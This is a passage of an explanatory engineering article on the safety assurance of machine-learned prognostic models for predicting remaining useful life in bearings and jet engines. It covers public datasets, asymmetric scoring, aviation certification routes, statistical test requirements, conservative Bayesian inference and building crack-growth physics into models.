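# Safety assurance of machine-learned fault prognostics: what prior knowledge adds and where it fails

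## What does a prognostic model predict, and which of its errors are dangerous?

Prognostics is the branch of maintenance engineering that predicts how a fault or wear process will develop in equipment, usually jet engines, gearboxes, bearings or batteries, and when that equipment will no longer do its job. The time left until that point is the remaining useful life, or RUL. *Damage Propagation Modeling in a Particle Filtering Framework* (Saha, Saxena and colleagues, 2009) uses the term for the predicted time at which a component stops performing a particular function.

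Such a prediction is useful only because somebody acts on it. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics*, distinguish corrective maintenance, which follows a fault, from preventive maintenance, which follows a timetable that designers usually fix in advance. Predictive maintenance is scheduled using a forecast instead. If the forecast is good, an operator can use more of a part's life without letting it fail, but a bad forecast can leave a failing part in an aircraft.

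Many of these forecasts now come from machine learning, in which a program derives the link between sensor readings and remaining life from past examples. Because the link isn't written down as an equation, nobody can check it line by line. This has led to interest in building known physics into such programs, and to the question of how far that helps to show they are safe.

### Four tasks, one bearing

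*Overview of Publicly Available Degradation Data Sets* (Mauthe, Braun and colleagues, 2024) divides equipment monitoring into four tasks. Fault detection establishes only whether a fault is present. Diagnosis identifies its cause. Health assessment estimates how far the damage has gone, or the current risk of failure. Prognosis predicts the future course of the damage or the remaining useful life (RUL).

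A ball bearing has two steel rings, called races, with balls rolling between them in a cage. *PRONOSTIA*, by Nectoux, Gouriveau and colleagues, describes a French test rig built to wear bearings out in hours. Suppose a bearing on this rig will last five hours. The shaft turns at 1,800 revolutions per minute, a pneumatic jack loads the bearing with 4,000 newtons, and two accelerometers sample its vibration 25,600 times a second. After three hours, the vibration becomes stronger than a healthy bearing's. Noticing this change is detection. Working out that a flake of metal has broken from the outer race, and not from a ball, is diagnosis. Estimating the size of the pit it left is health assessment. Predicting that the bearing has about two hours left is prognosis.

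Real bearings degrade less regularly. On the PRONOSTIA test rig, several parts of a bearing could wear at once, and the vibration frequencies engineers normally use to tell a race fault from a cage fault did not distinguish them. Some bearings degraded steadily, but others showed little sign of trouble until a sudden change near the end of their lives. A detector might still catch that change, but it leaves a prognostic model very little data to extrapolate from.

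The tasks also depend on one another. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) lists the histories of nine simulated jet engines. Five of them began to degrade abnormally at flight 17, yet they reached the end of their lives anywhere between flights 66 and 89. Even perfect detection would leave that full range of possible lifetimes, but diagnosing the fault narrows it. The three engines with a fault only in the high-pressure turbine lasted 75 to 89 flights, while the two whose low-pressure turbine was also degrading lasted 66 and 71.

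### Remaining life, and the records needed to learn it

If an item reaches its failure threshold at time T, its remaining useful life at an earlier time t is

R(t) = T − t.

Remaining useful life (RUL) can be measured in hours, flights or charge cycles. An engine that reaches its failure threshold at cycle 75 has an RUL of 35 at cycle 40. RUL is hard to predict because nobody knows the threshold time, T, until the item reaches it, and T depends on how the operator uses the item in the meantime. The physical model of an aircraft engine bearing in *Physics-based Remaining Useful Life Prediction for Aircraft Engine Bearing Prognosis* therefore produces a distribution of possible lives. It combines the expected operating conditions with the time that a spall (the pit left by broken-off metal) needs to grow to a set size.

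The failure threshold is a choice. Battery researchers commonly define the end of a cell's life as the point where its capacity falls to 80% of nominal, although the cell still works. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, by Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, defines failure of a simulated jet engine as the point where the smallest of several operating margins reaches zero. These margins include the distance from compressor stall and from the exhaust temperature limit. A single number meant to track degradation like this is called a health indicator. In service, software has to compute the indicator from sensor data, and one simple way to predict failure is to extrapolate it to the threshold. The forecast can be no better than the indicator, and an indicator that stays flat until the last minutes before failure is of little use.

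To learn RUL directly, a program needs examples labelled with the correct RUL. These come from run-to-failure trajectories, the full sensor records of single units from healthy operation to failure. Once the failure time T is known, subtracting any earlier time from T gives the correct RUL at that moment. A part that a mechanic replaces after 1,000 flights, before it fails, provides much less information because it would have lasted longer by an unknown amount.

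Most parts in safety-critical service are replaced before they fail, so industries with better safety practice have fewer failures to learn from. Saxena (2010) noted in *Simulating Degradation Data for Prognostic Algorithm Development* that systems that run to failure often lack suitable instruments, while operators keep well-instrumented systems from failing, or repair them and erase the signs of a growing fault. Manufacturers are also reluctant to publish the failures they do record, partly for legal reasons (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021, *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics*).

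Researchers fall back on laboratory tests and simulation, and much of the literature relies on a few public datasets. The most familiar is C-MAPSS, named after NASA's Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation, a computer model of a large turbofan engine. NASA's *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data* (2025) has four sets, FD001 to FD004. FD001 has 100 training engines, one flight condition and one type of fault, while FD004 has about 250 training engines, six conditions and two types of fault. Training records run to failure, but test records stop earlier, and the prognostic model has to predict how many cycles are left. Ramasso and Saxena's *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (2014) reviewed 40 studies, of which 22 had used FD001 and three had used FD004.

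In C-MAPSS, the start of a fault does not depend on how the engine has flown, so a model can learn how faults grow but not when they begin. N-CMAPSS, the 2021 successor from Arias Chao and colleagues, removes that limitation by starting a fault once a component has absorbed more energy than it can withstand. It contains 128 simulated engines with seven failure modes, flown through climb, cruise and descent profiles from a real commercial jet.

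For bearings, the PRONOSTIA set (also called PHM2012, after the competition that used it) has six complete training records and 11 truncated test records, all from physical tests. The bearings lasted from one to seven hours. The Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) set contains recordings of bearings into which experimenters had machined defects. Mauthe and colleagues classify it as a diagnosis dataset. It has no wear histories, so good results on it are not evidence about RUL prediction. The Severson battery set covers 124 commercial lithium-ion cells under 72 fast-charging regimes, with lives of 150 to 2,300 cycles.

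### Physical models, learned models and their assumptions

A physical model calculates how damage from a mechanism such as fatigue, wear or corrosion will grow, while a purely data-driven model learns from sensor histories. According to Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, physical models are interpretable and robust but require thorough knowledge of the system and a lot of work that rarely carries over to another machine. They add that data-driven models are easier to build and reuse but extrapolate poorly beyond their training data and can produce physically implausible results.

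Engineers combine physical knowledge with machine learning to try to get some of the advantages of both. A hybrid model connects a physical model to a separate learned one, while a physics-informed model is a learned model with known physical relations in its data, structure or training.

Even a purely data-driven model rests on assumptions. Infinitely many rules linking sensor readings to remaining life can fit the same twenty run-to-failure trajectories, yet predict different remaining lives for a twenty-first engine. Inductive bias, in the broad sense, is any assumption that leads a learning algorithm to some of these predictions rather than others. An engineer who knows that cracked steel does not heal can introduce such a bias by training the model on simulated records in which damage only grows, choosing a model structure that cannot predict a recovery, or penalising predicted recoveries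 during training.

Some of the physics-informed literature uses "inductive bias" more narrowly. Braun and colleagues, like Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) in *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, use it only for assumptions in the model's structure. They call an assumption that enters through the data an "observational bias" and one that enters through training a "learning bias". The broad sense suits a discussion of safety better, because a false assumption can do harm whichever way it enters.

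Accepted engineering knowledge can also be wrong in a particular case. The standard L10 rule estimates the life that 90% of a population of bearings should exceed. Nectoux and colleagues found that its estimates did not match how long bearings lasted on their rig.

Saxena chose an exponential law for fault growth in C-MAPSS because the common models of degradation share that behaviour, and N-CMAPSS keeps an exponential form for abnormal wear. A learner with exponential wear built in therefore has an advantage on both simulated datasets that it may not have on real engines.

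### Late errors and early errors

The dangerous errors are missing a fault and overestimating remaining useful life (RUL), because either can leave a part in service until it fails. False alarms and underestimates of RUL mostly cost money, through needless inspections and the removal of sound parts. *Predictive Maintenance* (2026), a study of combat aircraft engines, makes the same distinction between errors that could lead to in-flight failure and errors that lead only to early replacement and financial loss. But the second kind can also reduce safety, because every removal is an opportunity for a maintenance mistake, and crews who get many false alarms may stop believing the true ones.

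A lower alarm threshold catches faults earlier but causes more false alarms, so a designer cannot simply minimise the dangerous errors and accept the rest. *Predicting Bearings' Degradation Stages* (2022) identifies this conflict as a particular problem in the early stages of bearing damage. The conflict is worse because faults are rare. If one flight in 10,000 has a detectable fault and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy flights, maintainers will see about 100 false alarms for every real fault.

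The usual measure of accuracy for RUL is the root-mean-square error, which squares each error and so treats late and early predictions alike. The organisers of a 2008 prediction contest on simulated engines instead used an asymmetric measure, now commonly called the NASA score. Let d be the predicted RUL minus the true RUL, in cycles. Each test engine adds exp(d/10) − 1 to the score if the prediction is late (d above zero) and exp(−d/13) − 1 if it is early. A lower score is better.

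| Size of error | Cost if late | Cost if early | Squared error, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 0.65 | 0.47 | 25 |
| 20 cycles | 6.4 | 3.7 | 400 |
| 50 cycles | 147 | 46 | 2,500 |

The score is still in use; *CruiseBench* (2026), a benchmark built on N-CMAPSS, reports it alongside the root-mean-square error. But both *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) and *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Using Temporal Deep Degradation Network for Complex Machinery* (2022) warn that it is sensitive to outliers. Ramasso and Saxena put the best total score on the 2008 contest's 218 test engines at 512, and a single prediction about 62 cycles too late would have added that much by itself.

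On the final validation set the best total was 5,636. That set had 435 engines, which accounts for a doubling of the total. The organisers had also changed the spread of remaining lives, partly to expose entries that capped their predictions to avoid the penalty for late predictions. One of the winning teams had used such a cap. A cap is a sensible precaution, but it can improve a score without revealing anything more about a particular engine.

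The formula also varies between papers. Arias Chao and colleagues printed it without the "− 1" and summed it over sensor samples, so a perfect forecast on their 1.2 million test samples would score 1.2 million instead of zero.

The PRONOSTIA competition penalized late predictions more heavily, relative to early ones, than the NASA formula does. Nectoux and colleagues gave a perfect prediction one point and halved the score for every 5% of the true RUL by which a prediction was late, but only for every 20% by which it was early. The ratio is four to one, against 13 to 10 in the NASA formula, even though a late forecast is surely no more dangerous on a test rig than on an airliner. The PRONOSTIA score also cannot fall below zero, so a prediction 500% too long scores hardly any worse than one 50% too long, which already earns almost nothing.

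The NASA score and the squared error are reasonable ways to rank contestants, but neither is a safety requirement. If one engine has 120 cycles left and is predicted to have 140, and another has 15 left and is predicted to have 35, both errors get a NASA score of 6.4 and a squared error of 400. Later predictions may correct the first error during the months of flying that remain. But if the operator of the second engine plans to remove it after 30 more cycles, it will fail before it is removed.

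A safety requirement would limit the probability that each item in service fails before it is removed. A good total score across a fleet does not show that this limit is met, because accurate predictions for most engines can outweigh a fatal error for another. The limit would also have to reflect the consequences of failure. Predictions for a bearing in a factory fan and one in a helicopter gearbox may receive the same score if the bearings wear at the same rate, even though failure in the gearbox is more dangerous.

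## What must be shown before a prediction may replace an inspection?

Aviation authorities already let some monitoring systems take over work from inspectors. With this permission, known as airworthiness credit, a system may replace a maintenance task, lengthen the interval between tasks, or stand in for a task the aircraft would otherwise have needed. Most scheduled inspections find no defect, according to *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025), so airlines want this credit. But inspections also catch the rare failing bearing, so an applicant for credit has to show that the system would catch it too.

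### How a monitor earns credit

Airliner maintenance programmes come from a method called MSG-3, which Rajamani describes in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*. Before a new aircraft enters service, its manufacturer, the main suppliers and the authorities go through the ways each of its functions can fail. At Level 1 of the analysis, they grade how serious each failure would be. At Level 2, they assign a task to each cause of failure, such as lubrication, a visual check, a detailed inspection or the replacement of a part. If no task can keep the aircraft safe, the manufacturer should redesign the system.

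Level 3 is a recent addition that an international board of regulators developed through papers dated 2018, 2021 and 2023. At this level, the manufacturer compares a monitoring function with the task chosen at Level 2. The monitor may replace that task entirely or be combined with it in a hybrid, usually with the old task done less often. Level 3 applies only to the tasks that MSG-3 generates. Manufacturers list certain mandatory tasks separately, such as retiring a life-limited part after a set amount of use.

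Helicopters had guidance much earlier, in 2003, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published Miscellaneous Guidance 15 (MG 15) as part of its Advisory Circular 29-2C. It deals with health and usage monitoring systems, which mainly analyse vibration from a helicopter's transmission. The FAA treated monitoring as a single function, from the sensor on the gearbox to the computer on the ground. It accepted that the ground computer might be an ordinary commercial machine, and suggested safeguards such as dissimilar hardware, parallel paths for retrieving data and independently developed software.

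The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), or AC 43-218, applies the same end-to-end approach to aircraft in general. Rajamani notes that it came from the FAA's Flight Standards staff, who are responsible for keeping aircraft airworthy after delivery, and that it also covers training, data security and the list of equipment that must work before departure.

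SAE International's *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit* (ARP7122, 2025) is an engineering standards body's checklist of nine design questions. Question 1 is whether a monitoring solution is justified. Questions 2 to 7 cover its design and the safeguards against its failure, including the criteria for success (question 4). Questions 8 and 9 cover documentation, upkeep and continued validation. Rajamani, a long-standing member of SAE's committees, describes the checklist as a roadmap that adds nothing radically new. The checklist does not specify how much evidence is enough. It is due to replace SAE International's engine document, *A Process for Utilizing Aerospace Propulsion Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, under which the applicant and the regulator agree on the level of integrity and the safeguards.

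Rajamani thinks these documents make it hard to argue that regulators oppose monitoring. Meissner and colleagues, however, find no equivalent of the helicopter guidance for large aeroplanes, and they report that monitors in service are mostly used on non-critical systems or to help airlines avoid unplanned breakdowns.

### The oil-debris example

Rajamani illustrates credit with an engine bearing. When the bearing begins to spall, flakes of metal enter the oil, where a magnetic chip detector collects them. A mechanic inspects the detector every 100 flight hours. The manufacturer then installs a sensor that continuously measures debris in the flowing oil and raises an alert when the measurement exceeds a threshold. With the sensor in place, the manufacturer determines that the mechanic need only inspect the detector every 500 hours. Rajamani values this maintenance credit at 400 flight hours'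 worth of inspections. If the sensor had been part of the original engine, there would have been no 100-hour check to compare it with, so he uses the broader term airworthiness credit.

The saving is easy to calculate, but the effect on safety depends on figures that the example does not include. Suppose debris becomes detectable 300 flight hours before the bearing fails, and each chip check finds it nine times out of ten, independently of the other checks. On the old schedule three checks fall within those 300 hours, and the chance that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. On the new schedule there is a 40% chance that no check falls within the 300 hours, and a 60% chance that one does. If m is the probability that the sensor misses the fault, the probability that nobody notices it is

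m × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10) = 0.46m.

To be no worse than the old schedule, the sensor may miss at most 0.001/0.46 of faults, or about 0.22%. If the manufacturer abolished the chip checks, the limit would be 0.1%. Keeping the 500-hour check therefore only about doubles the allowed miss rate. The check is a weak safeguard in this example because the interval between checks is longer than the time a fault takes to develop.

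The calculation also assumes that the sensor and the chip detector fail independently. Both need metal to reach the oil, so both would miss a crack that sheds very little, and the figure of 0.46m would be too optimistic.

### Why a monitor becomes as critical as the part it protects

While inspections continue as before, a monitor that fails to raise an alarm does little harm, because a mechanic will still look at the part. Once the operator relies on the monitor to postpone the inspection, the same failure can leave a failing part in service. Rajamani explains that this is why the FAA's guidance in AC 43-218 treats a monitor as safety-critical if the system it protects is safety-critical. Under ARP7122, the monitor's integrity also has to match the possible consequences for the aircraft.

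Aviation expresses this through development assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Developers must produce more evidence for higher levels. If the failure of a gearbox bearing could bring down a helicopter, a monitor that is the only protection against that failure belongs at level A, even if it is a small program on an office computer.

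Regulators usually want an independent fallback, partly because it can reduce that burden and partly because a monitor can break down or lose its data link, in which case the operator needs another way to establish that the aircraft is airworthy. Meissner and colleagues add a commercial reason. The airlines' trade association, IATA, insists that operators be able to opt out of a monitoring system, so a conventional task has to remain available. Under MSG-3, such a task always exists, because monitors are allowed only as replacements for tasks already chosen. ARP7122 is meant to allow designs with no conventional task. Such a design would need other safeguards, such as a second sensor that works on a different physical principle.

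### What learned components add

Most of this guidance assumes that an engineer can trace each requirement to some lines of code and test those lines. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists ways a neural network breaks that assumption. Its behaviour comes from data, and its numerical weights do not correspond to individual requirements. Test coverage also stops being a useful measure of test quality. Software testers normally check that their tests exercise every part of the program, but every input to a neural network exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while establishing almost nothing.

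The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its answer learning assurance: planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the trained component meets its requirements, copes with disturbances and performs adequately on data not used to train it. Conventional development is often drawn as a V that runs down from system requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, forming a W.

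For a bearing monitor, the developer would first write requirements for the learned component and define its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The domain might include shaft speeds, loads, oil temperatures, sensor positions and types of fault. The developer would then collect data to cover the domain, train the model, and test it on separate data. After that, the developer would convert the model to run on its final computer, show that the conversion has not made it worse, and test the whole system. If the operator later changes to an oil in which debris behaves differently, the monitor may be operating outside its domain even though neither the engine nor the software has changed.

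It is hard to show that the data cover the domain. *MLEAP*, an EASA research project by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the methods they tried could isolate even a few of these factors, and all the methods needed careful expert interpretation. Their test cases were air traffic speech, visual inspection of aircraft and collision avoidance. Prognostics is likely to be harder because run-to-failure records are scarce.

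EASA also wants developers to use generalisation bounds to quantify how far performance could fall on new data. Galibert and colleagues warn that these bounds are easy to misunderstand, and that some of the measures behind them go up when actual generalisation goes down. Even a valid bound usually assumes the new data come from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee when operating conditions change.

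The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. The best-known involves a neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose it because it was only advisory, at level D, and they agreed on evidence about its design, operating domain, training data and test performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, consider the project proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning. The project is weaker support for a bearing monitor, because a pilot can judge a suggested altitude but nobody in the aircraft can see the bearing.

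The FAA has also worked with NASA and industry on a different basis for approval, the overarching properties. Instead of following a prescribed list of activities, the developer argues that the product has three properties. Intent means that the written description of the product's behaviour captures what people need from it. Correctness means that the product behaves as described under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not needed for that behaviour does no unacceptable harm. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) discusses these properties in relation to airborne machine learning. They suit a learned monitor in that they do not presuppose lines of code, but innocuity is hard to show because no engineer can identify the weights in a network that its intended function doesn't need.

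### The standards are not finished

The joint standard for airborne machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the publication date and reported about 1,800 unresolved comments from the first ballot. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a working group meeting on 7 December and gives mid-2027 as the due date for the supporting documents, which include worked use cases.

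The first edition will cover only models trained offline on labelled examples and fixed before use, and only up to level C. EASA will also initially reject learned components at levels A and B. A learned monitor that is the only protection against a catastrophic bearing failure therefore has no accepted route to approval, however accurate it is. The draft's stated domains are airborne systems and air traffic management, so it may not apply to a prognostic model on an airline's ground computers. ARP7122 covers such a model but gives no detailed guidance on learning.

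According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA also objects that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It would like requirements and evidence for the finished model's measurable characteristics, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and its behaviour outside the intended domain.

EASA is also writing binding rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A draft from EASA (2026), open for comment until 12 August, extends its non-binding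 guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check in a safety-related activity, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. In maintenance, a model used to decide where a mechanic looks first could therefore be exempt from qualification, but a model used to skip the inspection could not, because nobody would then check its output.

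### Other industries and the AI Act

Process plants, railways and much industrial machinery follow the functional safety standard IEC 61508 or standards derived from it. IEC 61508 grades protective functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that it fails when needed. This measure applies easily to a fault monitor, which is needed whenever a fault develops. But the 2010 edition gives little guidance on learned software, and it advises against AI-based fault correction above SIL 1.

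ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, begins to fill the gap. It sorts applications by how much the AI influences safety, and AI technologies by whether existing standards can cover them. It is a technical report and contains no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, that would include them.

Nuclear regulators have long experience of software whose reliability is hard to prove. For a computer-based protection system, Britain's nuclear regulator expects one argument about the quality of development and a separate one based on an independent examination of the finished product, which can include statistical testing. This is a sensible model for learned monitors because it would satisfy both EASA's interest in process and the FAA's interest in the result.

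The EU's AI Act applies across industries. A 2026 amendment postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery and aviation are treated differently. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. When it makes rules for aviation, it must take the Act's requirements into account. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds this aviation duty to seven articles of the aviation law.

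The amended Act also clarifies that an AI system used only to optimise performance or improve efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A bearing model that only helps a factory order spare parts could therefore fall outside the definition, but become a safety component once the factory stops inspecting the bearing.

### Why testing alone falls short

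Suppose a monitor misses an unknown fraction p of faults. Here a miss includes a prediction of remaining life so late that the part fails before anyone removes it. If testers expose the monitor to n independent faults, the probability that it misses none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so good a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 faults and no misses. If the predictor misses one, they need about 4,700 faults.

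| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no miss | Faults needed with one miss | IEC 61508 level with this upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 50 | SIL 1 |
| 1% | 300 | 470 | SIL 2 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | SIL 3 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | SIL 4 |

Few operators will ever see 3,000 faults. If a bearing fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each will have 30 faults a year and take a century to reach 3,000. Public datasets contain far fewer faults. If a monitor gave proper warning for all 11 test bearings in the PRONOSTIA set, that would show a miss rate below about 24%, and only for bearings on that rig.

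Developers also cannot solve the problem by cutting each record into many short samples. Samples from one failing bearing are not independent, so 3,000 samples from 30 bearings count as closer to 30 faults. Simulation can supply any number of faults, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Testers can also damage parts deliberately, although a machined notch may not behave like a crack that has grown in service. If the developer retrains the model or adjusts its alarm threshold after seeing the results, the test has become part of development and the count of faults should start again.

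Testing is still useful despite these numbers. Thirty independent faults are enough to rule out a monitor that misses one in ten, and a few failures can quickly expose a bad design. But the 0.1% limit in the oil-debris example is too low for most test programmes to demonstrate, even though it came from ordinary assumptions about three mechanical checks. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

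### Letting prior knowledge into the argument

The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but an engineer usually knows more. For example, spalling releases metal and a debris sensor has a known detection limit, so even before testing there may be good physical grounds to expect few misses. It is difficult to decide how much weight this knowledge deserves.

Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of testing that each condition needs. If a well-established law describes how a bearing's vibration changes with load, tests at a few loads may support a claim about the loads in between, which would otherwise each need their own evidence. However, if the law does not hold at high load, the tests do not support the claim for the high loads that were not tested.

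Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include prior knowledge in the statistics. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set it out in 2011 for software-based safety systems. Ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a complete prior distribution, a degree of belief in every possible miss rate, which few engineers could honestly supply. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the miss rate is no more than 0.01%". The analyst then considers every prior distribution that agrees with the statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

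Let θ be the prior confidence that the miss rate is no more than ε, and let b be the larger rate that the applicant wants to rule out. In the least favourable case, the belief θ sits exactly at ε, while the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, sits just above b, where an unacceptable monitor has the best chance of passing the tests. After n faults with no misses, the confidence that the miss rate is no more than b is at least

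θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With ε at 0.01% and b at 0.1%, the number of faults needed for 95% confidence is as follows.

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Faults needed with no miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior knowledge can replace more than two-thirds of the testing, but weak prior knowledge does not reduce it. At 50%, the method requires slightly more testing than the 3/n rule.

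The main objection is that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence, which no experiment has produced. As the last row of the table shows, someone who begins with 95% confidence needs no tests. Suppose an applicant claims 90% confidence before testing, runs 830 tests without a miss and reports 95%. If the evidence justified starting at only 80%, the correct final figure is 89%; if it justified only 50%, the correct figure is 68%. Experts are often overconfident, and an applicant has a financial interest in a high starting figure.

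The prior belief and the tests may also rest on the same assumption. For example, a team might cite a crack-growth law as grounds for confidence, build the law into its model, and then test the model on faults simulated with the same law. The formula would count the prior belief and the test results as separate evidence, although a single mistake about crack growth would undermine both. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent of one another. Salako and Zhao showed in 2023 that this assumption can make such assessments far too optimistic, and proposed a version that allows for doubt about independence.

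Defenders of the method can fairly reply that every safety argument involves judgement, and that it is better to state that judgement as a number a regulator can challenge. That seems right, but it makes the method more useful for examining an argument than for shortening one. A regulator could ask what value of θ an applicant needs, and then whether the physics supports it. A physical relation that the model only tends to follow, because of a penalty during training, would support less confidence than one that holds for every input. Even a relation that always holds in the model provides no evidence about misses unless it also holds in the bearing.

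### An assurance case for one bearing monitor

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a learned model might use oil-debris counts and vibration from one main-shaft bearing in a jet engine to predict the bearing's remaining life. The operator wants to check the chip detector every 500 flight hours instead of every 100. The top claim of the assurance case is that this bearing will be no more likely to fail in flight than under the old schedule. With the figures assumed earlier, that claim depends on the following.

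| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The monitor needs assurance at level C or below. | An analysis of what happens to the aircraft if the bearing fails, with the regulator's agreement on how much the 500-hour check counts |
| Every relevant fault gives a detectable sign at least 300 flight hours before failure. | Workshop findings from dismantled engines, rig tests, and the physics of spall growth |
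| Engines stay within the operational design domain, or the operator returns to 100-hour checks. | Service data on loads, speeds, temperatures and oil, and a test of the procedure for returning |
| The data cover that domain, and the test bearings played no part in training or tuning. | Records of where each bearing's data came from, and an expert review of the gaps |
| The physical relations built into the model hold for this bearing. | Measurements the developers did not use to derive those relations, and an estimate of how late the predictions would be if the relations were wrong |
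| The monitor misses no more than 0.22% of faults. | About 1,400 independent faults without a miss, or about 360 given a justified 90% prior confidence in a rate of 0.01% |
| The model behaves acceptably between the tested conditions. | Robustness tests and, where feasible, formal proofs of the kind EASA and Collins tried on a bearing-life model in their ForMuLA project |
| The sensor and the chip check do not fail for the same reason. | An analysis of common causes, especially faults that shed little metal |
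| Lost or corrupted data never look like a healthy bearing. | Tests that interrupt each link from the sensor to the ground computer |
| Mechanics receive alerts in time and act on them. | Trials with realistic rates of false alarms |
| The claims remain true after approval. | Comparison of predictions with dismantled bearings, and a new assessment whenever developers retrain the model |

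## How is physical knowledge built into a learned prognostic model?

Engineers can build physical knowledge into the data a model learns from, its structure, the penalties applied during training, or a separate physical model that runs alongside it. The choice matters for an assurance case because only some of these methods make a physical relation hold for every input.

Braun and colleagues compare the ways of building in physical knowledge by how they affect the set of functions a model can represent. Structural constraints shrink this set, while extra data and penalties leave it unchanged and only make training more likely to produce some functions than others.

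### A crack that grows with every flight

Suppose a fuselage panel has a crack that grows slightly on each flight. Paris' law, which dates from 1963, gives the growth per load cycle:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Δσ√(πa).

Here a is the crack length and N is the number of cycles. The stress range Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. The stress intensity range ΔK measures how severely that load strains the metal at the crack tip. Engineers find C and m by testing the metal. ΔK rises as the crack lengthens, so growth accelerates.

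For m = 3, substituting the second equation into the first and separating the variables gives

a^(−3/2) da = C π^(3/2) (Δσ)³ dN.

Integrating from a starting length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives the number of cycles between them:

N = 2(1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁) / [C π^(3/2) (Δσ)³].

Suppose the crack starts at 5 mm, the limit is 50 mm, the stress range is 100 megapascals (MPa), each flight is one cycle, and C is 10⁻¹⁰ in units of metres and megapascals. The crack then takes about 34,700 flights to reach the limit. A 10% higher stress range divides that life by 1.1³ (1.331), which cuts it by 25% to 26,100 flights. An engineer who assumed 100 MPa when the true figure was 110 MPa would overestimate the life by 8,600 flights, even if they knew the metal's properties exactly.

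Airlines rarely measure the stress at a crack directly, but they record altitude, speed and weight, so the stress term is a natural part of the calculation to learn from data.

### Physics in the data

An engineer could use Paris' law to simulate 10,000 cracks with different starting lengths and stress ranges between 90 and 130 MPa, then train an ordinary neural network to predict the flights remaining. The network would probably learn that life falls steeply as the stress range increases, even though the law's cubic dependence on stress is not built into it.

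Deng and colleagues (2023), whose system Braun and colleagues describe, used simulated data in this way for bearings. Their simulator calculates how a bearing vibrates as a crack spreads and a spall grows. They fitted its damage parameters to real vibration records, then trained a network on simulated and measured data together to predict remaining useful life (RUL). To help the network transfer to a different machine, they gave more weight to bearings whose fitted parameters resembled those of the target bearing.

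The simulator is no longer used after training. The simulated data does not change which functions the network can represent, and it does not guarantee that the network's predictions obey the simulator's equations. In the crack example, the network might predict a longer life at 150 MPa than at 130 MPa, because no cracks were simulated at such a high stress.

Physics can also determine which features of the data a model receives. When a bearing has a pit in its outer race, the balls strike the pit at a frequency of

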